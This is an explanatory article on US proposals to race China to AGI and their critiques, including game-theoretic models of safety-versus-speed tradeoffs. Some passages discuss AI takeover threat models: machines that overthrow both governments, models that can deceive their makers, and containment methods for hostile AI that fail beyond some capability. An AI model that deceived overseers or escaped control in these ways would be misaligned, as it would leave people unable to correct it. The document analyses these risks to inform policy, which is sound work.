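# Critiques of proposals for a US-led AGI project to beat China

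## What the proposals ask for and why

Since 2023, some technologists, companies and official advisers in the United States have argued that their country, alone or with its allies, must build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. AGI is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Some of the proposals call for a national AGI project, a programme that the state leads or directs, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Others would leave the work to private companies or a coalition of democracies, and hold China back by denying it advanced chips. Critics answer that such a race makes war and loss of control more likely, rests on a mistaken picture of China, concentrates power at home and casts suspicion on Chinese people.

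Many on both sides belong to the AI safety community, a loose group of researchers, company staff, policy analysts and donors who think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who work to prevent one. Their central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers intend. They most fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The community has no common policy on China. Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes the race, describes a growing split into two camps, one of which thinks that superintelligence is inevitable and so wants its own side to build it first, and safely. The same person can also worry about the risks and want to win. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes at the start of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he concentrates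 on risks because they are the only obstacle to a very good future for humanity. Later in the essay, he asks democracies to gain the upper hand in AI.

A few more terms recur in the debate. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly all cognitive tasks. Several of the proposals expect it soon after AGI, through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. Racing means pursuing AI policy with the main aim of reaching AGI before a rival. The proposals usually name the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), China's ruling party, as that rival. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and export controls are the US and allied limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Usage varies between writers. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* points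 out that Amodei's preferred term, "powerful AI", refers to what others call AGI or even superintelligence.

### A project led by the state

One early plan for a Manhattan Project in AI was meant to make AI safe, not to beat China. Samuel Hammond, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, published *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* in Politico in May 2023. As his interviewers at the Center for Humane Technology remarked, he came from outside the usual AI safety circles, but he started from the safety community's central worry. He wrote that the first Manhattan Project had opened the way to unimaginable destruction and that the new one should prevent such destruction.

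Hammond wanted the government to bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. The government would also build its own data centres, cut off from outside networks so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. It would compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research and to train and test risky models in secure facilities. It would give outside scientists access to large models, and it would train models for its own use, partly as a hedge against corporate power.

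*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a follow-up post from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes how the project would work. Officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee a joint venture that the companies would have to join. Companies could keep working freely on existing models. Those building models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to disclose their plans, accept audits and keep the weights private. (Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.) The largest training runs could take place only in government data centres, some of them top secret. Hammond put the cost of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money and the upper estimate for training GPT-4 at $200 million. On these figures, a few billion dollars would let the government train models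 that no company could yet afford, including dangerous ones, and learn years early what they can do.

Neither text mentions China. Hammond hoped to forestall an arms race among American companies. Instead of a victory, he imagined domestic rules that could grow into an international agency, as the International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of a 1946 report with roots in the Manhattan Project. Critics of a race with China are mistaken when they cite his title as an example of one. The confusion is understandable, since "Manhattan Project for AI" soon had two opposed meanings. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, noted that people were asking about such a project either to advance the technology or to constrain it.

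Leopold Aschenbrenner recast the idea as a race against China in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. A course page at Aalborg University ranks the series among the most hawkish mainstream views on AI governance. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. He thinks formal nationalisation is possible but unnecessary, and expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of cloud providers, laboratories and government.

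The security services are central to this plan. Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese spies could easily steal both the algorithms and the weights from American laboratories as they stand, and that no private company could withstand a determined effort by China's intelligence service. He therefore wants the US intelligence community to help secure AGI: extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, less freedom to leave, and physical protection for the data centres. He thinks slowing China depends largely on this kind of security. He praises the export controls but doubts they are enough.

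He also wants the government involved for a reason largely separate from China: he considers it reckless to leave a weapon as powerful as superintelligence under the sole command of a company's chief executive, who might use it to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, laws, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed in their first test. He suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, a safeguard the Manhattan Project lacked because Congress did not know about it.

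Abroad, Aschenbrenner proposes two circles of partners. The inner circle, for which he lists Britain, Japan, South Korea and the core NATO allies, would pool resources to build superintelligence, as Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to do for the atomic bomb in the secret Quebec Agreement. Members of the outer circle, which would be open to non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition would not use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dual-use applications. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* proposes approaching Beijing only once it is clear that the United States will decisively win, and offering China a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for non-proliferation and safety rules.

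It is fair to read Aschenbrenner as an advocate of the project, although he insists that his main claim about it is descriptive, namely that it will happen whether anyone likes it or not. He calls the project the only sane option, says that an earlier start seems better, and tells laboratories that they have a duty to work with the military. But he is uneasy about it, and admits he is not confident that a government project would handle the safety problems competently.

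Five months later, on 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, this was the first of 32 recommendations, and it included a role for the Pentagon. The commission stressed partnerships between government and companies but offered no specific investment plan. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

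The letter that opens the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) describes the commission's mandate as reporting on what trade and economic ties with China mean for US national security. The safety problem it lists among the year's main topics is unregulated Chinese consumer goods. Because the commission is not a safety body, its recommendation shows that the case for racing can be made without any concern about loss of control, and critics who quote it as evidence of what the safety community wants are mistaken. Some writers have tried to combine racing with safety. An opinion article in the *Las Vegas Review-Journal*, for example, backed the commission's project while asking that it give priority to alignment research.

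The most detailed plan of this type, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), followed in April 2025. Much of it covers security: guarding the buildings, checking hardware and software suppliers for sabotage, screening staff, and stopping electronic emissions from leaking secrets. It also covers the chain of command, ownership, funding, and how to control the AI itself.

### A coalition of democracies, and private companies behind export controls

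In Amodei's plan, states work together and companies build the AI. In the section of *Machines of Loving Grace* on peace and governance, he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats. His "current guess" at a remedy is what he calls an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. With the resulting lead, even a temporary one, the coalition would use AI to reach "robust military superiority" while sharing AI's benefits with every country willing to support it. As more states joined, the holdouts would grow more isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition.

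Amodei writes that, if all went well, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won. In this passage he calls for close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, but does not propose merging laboratories or building a secret site. He also does not single out China as the adversary there, although he writes of a second Cold War with a resurgent authoritarian bloc and of the failed hope that trade would liberalise China. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reports that the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military, also uses the word "entente", and that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

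Amodei later set a limit on what the coalition might do with its advantage. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he demands that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, The Decoder reported. Critics compare that demand with Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract.

Anthropic's own paper, *2028* (May 2026), is narrower and more practical. It compares two scenarios for 2028, the year by which Anthropic expects AI capable of transforming economies and militaries. In one, the United States and its allies lead by 12 to 24 months, and every company at the frontier is American. In the other, Chinese laboratories trail by only a few months, and China compensates by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. Anthropic attributes the difference between the scenarios to decisions US policymakers make in 2026.

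Those decisions mostly concern two ways Chinese companies gain access to American technology. The first is through American chips, which they smuggle or rent in data centres outside China. The export controls don't cover renting because the law applies to the sale of chips and not to remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to close that gap, but the Senate has not passed it. The second is distillation, in which a laboratory opens thousands of fraudulent accounts on an American model, collects its answers in bulk and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such attacks are illegal. It also wants more money for enforcement, tighter limits on chip-making tools and a push to sell American AI abroad. The government would have a smaller security role than in Aschenbrenner's plan, with agencies enforcing the rules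 and exchanging intelligence about attacks with the companies.

Anthropic expects the contest between the US and China to continue without a decisive victory, so its paper describes no settlement to follow one. It argues that a large lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing and improve the prospects for talks on AI safety. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in what it recommends, since measures against distillation and support for American exports would protect its sales. This stake doesn't refute its case, but its claims about Chinese theft and about how well the controls work need outside confirmation.

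### How far a single criticism reaches

Some proposals call for a nationalised or state-directed project, others for private laboratories protected by export controls, and others for a coalition of states. People who favour one of these may oppose another.

| Proposal | Who builds AGI | Role of the security services | Means of slowing China | What follows success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, 2023 | Companies in a compulsory joint venture, partly in state data centres | Small; civilian officials in charge, secret sites for the riskiest models | None | A model for an international agency |
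| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Merged laboratories under state direction | Central: vetting, surveillance, guarded sites | Protection against theft, export controls, allied hold on the supply chain | A deal with China from a winning position |
| Amodei, 2024 | Private companies working with democratic governments | Military superiority for the coalition | Blocking chips and equipment | Rivals accept the coalition's bargain |
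| The commission, 2024 | A programme that Congress funds, with private partners | A part for the Pentagon | The AGI proposal relies on speed | No settlement proposed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Private American companies | Enforcement and shared intelligence | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation | A continuing contest, with talks from strength |

In March 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that treating the competition like the Manhattan Project could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). This criticism applies to the proposals from Aschenbrenner and the commission, but Anthropic can agree with it and still want tighter chip controls. Evidence that export controls push China to build its own chip industry would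 seriously weaken the case for Amodei's and Anthropic's plans but would not affect Hammond's.

The advocates also raise some of the best objections to one another's proposals. Aschenbrenner argues for a state project because, he says, private companies cannot keep their secrets and competition could push all of them to rush through the dangerous period. If he is right, spies can erase the lead that companies have in Anthropic's favourable scenario. Anthropic denies that there is a finish line, which would rule out the decisive victory that Aschenbrenner's late offer to China depends on.

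### The argument they share

Under these differences lies a common line of reasoning. None of the texts sets it out in this form, but it runs as follows.

1. AGI is near.
2. The first state or coalition to hold it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
3. An authoritarian winner would be far worse than a democratic one.
4. China is racing to AGI, or will.
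5. A lead buys time for safety.

The conclusion is that the United States and its allies should get ahead of China and stay there. Aschenbrenner holds all five premises in their strongest form. Anthropic holds a softer version of premise 2, in which those in the lead shape rules and the military balance but never end the competition. The commission's argument doesn't require premise 5, and Hammond's requires only premise 1 and the belief that alignment is unsolved.

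**AGI is near.** Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude, or tenfold changes, in "effective compute". Its components multiply, as Dubach (2026) explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, so if developers use a hundred times more computing power and better algorithms make each unit a hundred times more productive, effective compute rises ten thousandfold. Extending such trends, Aschenbrenner projects that the intelligence explosion will be under way by 2028 or 2029 and that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. A critique in Lawfare counters with a survey in which AI researchers, on average, gave a 50 per cent chance of automating complex knowledge work such as AI research only by 2060. It adds that a delay of even ten years would change the right policy, because desperate measures to win by 2027 would no longer make sense and there would be time for safety research and for building trust between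 governments.

The second half of that objection has held up better than the first. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026. It reports that the model finds and combines software vulnerabilities on its own, and that it helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This is a company's account of its own product in a single field, but it makes a date of 2060 hard to rely on. Not all opponents of the race doubt the premise, either. Tegmark begins his attack on the entente by observing that humanity is getting closer to AGI.

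**The first to hold AGI gains a decisive advantage.** Aschenbrenner compares this advantage to the one the coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but a coalition whose military technology was roughly 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that if billions of automated scientists compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's lead did. He thinks the advantage would probably hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

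The Gulf War figures show what a large technological gap did to an army without nuclear weapons. They provide no evidence on whether the leading country could disarm a nuclear power without suffering a single successful strike in return, so that claim is conjecture. Strategic analysts also argue that rivals who believe the claim have a motive for a preventive attack, meaning the use of sabotage or military force to stop an opponent before it gains the expected advantage. Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives for first strikes will at first be "tremendous".

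**An authoritarian winner would be far worse.** Past dictators needed people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and the people given these orders could refuse. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner argue that AI would remove this check. Robotic police would not mutiny, and software could examine every citizen for signs of dissent, so a regime might make its rule permanent. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data for repression on a scale that human staff alone could not manage. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right and a free society can correct its mistakes, so his argument does not rest on American values being superior. He also says that he does not know the CCP's intentions.

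Most critics accept that a permanent dictatorship would be terrible, but they question how the proposals compare the United States with China. A writer in Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, and points to the recent conduct of the US government. Scholars of institutions ask what a secret project with superhuman surveillance tools would do to the checks on power that the case for the American side relies on. Critics who charge the proposals with xenophobia object to how they describe China and to the harm that description does to people.

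**The proposals assume that China is racing to build AGI, or will.** In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", without claiming that Beijing was already making an all-out effort. He gave two reasons why China could then catch up. The first was its capacity to build. In a decade it had added about as much electrical capacity as the United States has in total, and its factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough. The second was that it could steal the algorithms or the finished model weights. In 2026, Anthropic describes an effort already under way, with a Communist Party highly motivated to lead, tens of billions of dollars in state money, and talented laboratories that chase the frontier with smuggled chips and distilled models.

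Specialists on China dispute the claim that China is already racing by looking at what Beijing funds and says. The claim that China will race after the next breakthrough is harder to test, because its current policy can't show what its later policy will be. Historians approach this claim by studying earlier races that one side imagined or exaggerated. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related argument that *Situational Awareness* helps create the race it claims only to foresee. If American leaders act on the belief that China will race, they give Chinese leaders a reason to do so. The critique draws on securitisation theory, which studies how presenting an issue as a threat to survival makes exceptional measures seem justified.

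**A lead gives developers time for safety work.** This premise is the most persuasive one within the safety community, because it presents racing as a precaution rather than a danger. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects the hardest alignment problems to appear during the intelligence explosion, when systems improve so fast that researchers may lose track of what they are building. Developers might then need to pause, for example for six months, to get further assurance, or to move a large share of their compute from making models stronger to making them safe. Either choice would slow them relative to a rival. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind, and he thinks fear of the CCP would keep it from pausing at all.

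The claim depends on three conditions, which Aschenbrenner partly states. The leader must keep its secrets, because a rival that stole its model weights would already have caught up. The American laboratories must act together, since one that paused alone would fall behind the others, and this is one of his arguments for merging them. Someone in charge must also be willing to give up some of the lead for safety when the moment comes. Premise 5 is in tension with premise 2 here, because if a few months can decide who dominates the world, every month given up for safety looks very risky. Anthropic's version is less demanding, because it does not propose that the leader stop at any point. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate.

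Formal models test this premise most directly, by calculating how much safety competitors give up as the gap between them narrows. Much depends on which game the two countries are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Other critics examine whether developers and governments that already had a lead have used any of it to be more cautious.

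Aschenbrenner finally rejects the alternative of a safety treaty, which he calls fanciful. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive edge by cheating. With AGI, he says, a few months of secret work might provide that edge, and the temptation to cheat would break any agreement. He concludes that a healthy lead for the democracies is the main hope, and perhaps the only one. Advocates of diplomacy dispute his rejection of a treaty, since a gamble on winning the race is much harder to defend if the two governments could verify a limit on it.

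## Formal models: when racing defeats its own purpose

A country gains from winning the race to AGI only if it can control what it has built. Tegmark (2024) bases his case against Amodei's entente strategy on this condition in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes because uncontrollable machines overthrow both governments. He thinks that if the West pursues the entente strategy, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety to finish first.

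The argument assumes only that AGI, whenever it comes, will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark gives several reasons. Most alignment work trains language models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to have bad goals. The first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. Regulators require jet engine manufacturers to quantify failure rates, but when a reader sent Tegmark a plan for aligning AGI, he replied that it put no bound on the risk. He also distrusts companies that claim to have a secret plan for controlling AGI. A company that lost the race would much rather have its rival's AGI under control than have machines take over the Earth, so it would have good reason to publish its plan.

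Tegmark's view that control will come too late is informed by his MIT group's work on AI safety since 2017, but it is still a judgement, and experts disagree about it. If developers have even a fair chance of keeping control, the case for racing depends on the odds. Several readers of *The Hopium Wars* made this point in comments. One wrote that the best American strategy depends on how likely AGI is to take over, how bad a controlled Chinese AGI would be for the United States, and how likely China is to hold back if the United States does. Another split the danger of permanent authoritarian rule into two factors: the chance that people keep control of AI at all, and the chance that such rule follows if they do. People who agree on the second factor can still disagree about racing if they differ on the first. Formal models express quantities like these in equations.

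### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that most later ones cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, which represents its skill and resources, is drawn at random from between zero and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30 per cent risk of disaster.

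A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

They then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They imagine the teams reaching it step by step, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others.

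The arithmetic is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

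*s* = µ / (*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger µ raises it, because a team gains little by cutting corners when skill decides the race. When µ is close to zero, so that skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions at all.

Knowledge of capabilities usually makes matters worse. With µ at 1.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

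| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. If the top two teams are nearly tied, the leader takes almost no safety precautions.

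Adding teams can also lower the risk. When µ is high and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. At µ = 6 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to about half a per cent.

This model supports the claim by advocates of a US lead that a lead improves safety, since the leader takes more precautions as its margin grows. It also supports Aschenbrenner's plan to merge the American laboratories, because fewer teams usually means less risk. But teams in the model gain their lead by chance and sacrifice nothing for it, so the result supports using an existing lead for caution and does not support cutting safety now in the hope of a lead later. The argument for merging teams applies just as well to a joint project with China, and the measures Armstrong and colleagues suggest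 for lowering enmity, such as building trust between nations and sharing discoveries, conflict with most of the racing proposals.

The model also assumes that safety always slows development. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that AI systems may need some safety to work in the real world at all. To the extent that this is true, the pressure to cut corners is weaker than in the model. Much of what companies call safety work does make products more reliable, but it is less clear that companies would have a commercial reason to take precautions against a rare catastrophe.

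### Which game the two countries are in

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out that Armstrong's model does not explain why countries invest in speed. In their own game, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one will develop AGI. It receives a payoff, *A*, for being first, and the other receives a payoff, *B*, from adopting the technology afterwards. AGI from an accelerated programme carries higher risks, and both countries have the same information about the risks and rewards.

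The countries tend to accelerate, and can get stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring speed until the countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the risks and knows that the other does too.

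They call their model mathematically neutral. It does treat both countries alike, but its results depend on assumptions it can't test, and two of them matter a great deal here. The first is that one country is sure to build AGI, so cooperation can only mean building it more carefully, not leaving it unbuilt. The second is that *B* is positive, so the loser still gets something, whereas Aschenbrenner expects it to live under the winner's domination. A later RAND paper by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation.

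In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a country should not race even if it cares only about itself. They grant the main premises of advocates of racing for much of the argument. They start with a payoff table representing the advocates' view and revise it three times. The numbers below are the payoffs to one country, and the table is the same for its rival.

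| Stage of the argument | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back alone | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After counting the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

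In the opening version of the game, a country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Lowering the payoff of a mutual race to 1 makes that outcome worse for both countries but does not change either one's choice, since 1 is still better than 0. Critics who only list the dangers of a race have therefore not yet given either government a reason to stay out of it.

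Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage may require a very large lead. If AI improves in steps, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Rivals can also steal model weights or sabotage data centres before the gap gets that large. An intelligence explosion might open a large gap quickly, but it would also make loss of control more likely. A government that lost control of its AI would have no advantage to use.

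They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at this point. That is true in the strict sense, because racing and restraint now both earn 3 against a rival that holds back. But against a rival that races, racing still earns 1 and restraint earns 0. Racing therefore never does worse than restraint, and a government worried that its rival might race would still choose it.

The last change turns the game into a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, above the 3 that a country gets by racing against a rival that holds back. They justify the increase by arguing that cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, would reduce AI's risks, and that cooperation might also make military escalation less likely. Much of the conclusion depends on this step, and they explicitly leave open how likely such cooperation is.

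They also warn readers to rely only on the order of the numbers, not their size. If the final figures are taken literally as an illustration, a country should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. At exactly one third, holding back and racing both have an average payoff of 5/3.

### Why safety research needs the ability to stop

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's most original point concerns alignment research, which is supposed to make the race safe. Advocates of racing often answer worries about loss of control by promising more of this research. They add that it needs frontier models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so slowing AI development would also slow safety work.

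The reply uses a simple framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a capability frontier, meaning the strongest AI it has built or deployed, and a safety range, meaning the strongest AI it could build or deploy safely. Safety research extends the range, while ordinary AI research advances the frontier. Tests and forecasts track how close the frontier is to the edge of the range. If the frontier is about to cross that edge, the developer must be able to stop or slow down, an ability Carlsmith calls capability restraint.

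Without that ability, much of safety research loses its use. A test may reveal that a model can deceive its makers, but the finding helps little if competition forces the company to release the model anyway. Methods for containing possibly hostile AI systems have the same weakness, since most researchers admit that these methods work only up to a certain level of capability. Racing weakens restraint because every pause gives ground to the rival, and so it undermines the research meant to protect the winner.

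Racing also directly reduces the time available for safety research. If it doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. They learn less from each generation, so at every level of capability they know less than they would have at the slower pace. This is a good answer to the claim that alignment research depends on frontier models. It may well depend on them, but at the slower pace researchers would have the same models for longer. The advantage of a slower pace shrinks if AI does most of the safety research and finishes in days what takes people months, although competition would then tempt developers to use that labour for capabilities instead.

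Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, and solving alignment completely would remove only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. People could still use an obedient AGI to seize power, and a threatened state could start a preventive war. A series of smaller shocks could weaken society until it collapsed, and competition could push people to gradually hand decisions over to machines. Dealing with these risks takes laws, agreements and public debate, which are slow and need openness, while a race rewards haste and secrecy.

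### The premises that make racing dangerous

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to superintelligence from premises that advocates of the race hold. These advocates assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that these assumptions are true, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

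Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if AI improved in a sudden leap. If progress were gradual, other states would see the danger coming and could keep pace or interfere. But developers are also most likely to lose control during a sudden leap, because methods that work on one system may fail on a far stronger one, and there would be little time to invent new ones. Losing control would also do the most damage in this case, because a system that can overwhelm the armed forces of any great power can overwhelm those of the country that built it.

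Rivals who understand the stakes would also respond. If they can't eliminate the US lead by stealing the research, they have a motive for a preventive attack. The United States could avoid this if China didn't notice the project, but then it would have no rival to race. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

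A country that avoided war and kept control of its system would still face the danger of concentrated power at home, because the few people in charge of the system would hold the same decisive power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman describe these three dangers as successive barriers to a victory worth having.

The argument applies most strongly to Aschenbrenner, because his case depends most on a decisive advantage. It applies much less to Anthropic, which expects a continuing contest. Without a sudden leap, rivals have less reason for a desperate attack, and developers have more time to correct mistakes. Katzke and Futerman allow for this position, writing that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

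They conclude from these dangers that states face a trust dilemma. In their sample table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0 (but only if one reads the column player's payoff first). Taken literally, these figures mean a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. The worse a mutual race is compared with mutual restraint, the less trust the two sides need, so even far from perfect verification of an agreement could be enough.

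Their claim that any non-negligible chance of disaster is enough to make both countries prefer restraint is too strong, however, and their own paper contains a counterexample. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if it doesn't. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. Only an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent would reverse the choice.

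*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, works out where the line runs. If neither country builds, both get 0. A country that wins and keeps control gains *W*, and the loser loses the same amount. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability *q*, both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. A country that builds while its rival holds back can therefore expect

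(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*

and it does better to hold back when this is negative, which happens when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the risk exceeds 10 per cent. If they weigh the same, the threshold is 50 per cent. Below the threshold, the advocates are right that the countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

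The post was partly an answer to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence has no parallel in AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and can retaliate if attacked. With AGI, he wrote, building and firing are the same act, and the loser cannot retaliate, so cooperation fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. On the post's figures, that holds only for someone who values victory at least as much as they dread catastrophe. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing to the rival would be, because a country cannot lose to a rival that holds back. The fear of losing matters again once a country doubts the rival's restraint, which is why the post treats verification as the hard part.

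The post also assumes that the risk is the same no matter who builds AGI or how fast they go. It therefore leaves out the danger added by competition itself, which is the effect Armstrong and colleagues set out to study.

### A worked example

The next calculation adds that effect back, using invented figures for illustration. It assumes, as Armstrong and RAND do, that somebody will build AGI in any case. A government values its own victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's victory at *v*, which corresponds to 1 − *e* in Armstrong's model. If the government does not race, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and it has an even chance of winning if no catastrophe happens. Racing raises that chance to 0.8 but also raises the risk of catastrophe to *r*.

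Holding back is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*). Racing is worth (1 − *r*) × (0.8 + 0.2*v*). Racing pays as long as the second amount is larger, which means as long as

*r* < 1 − 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) / (0.8 + 0.2*v*)

| Value of a rival's victory (*v*) | Value of holding back | Value of racing if no catastrophe follows | Racing pays if its risk of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | about 44% |
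| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.96 | about 16% |

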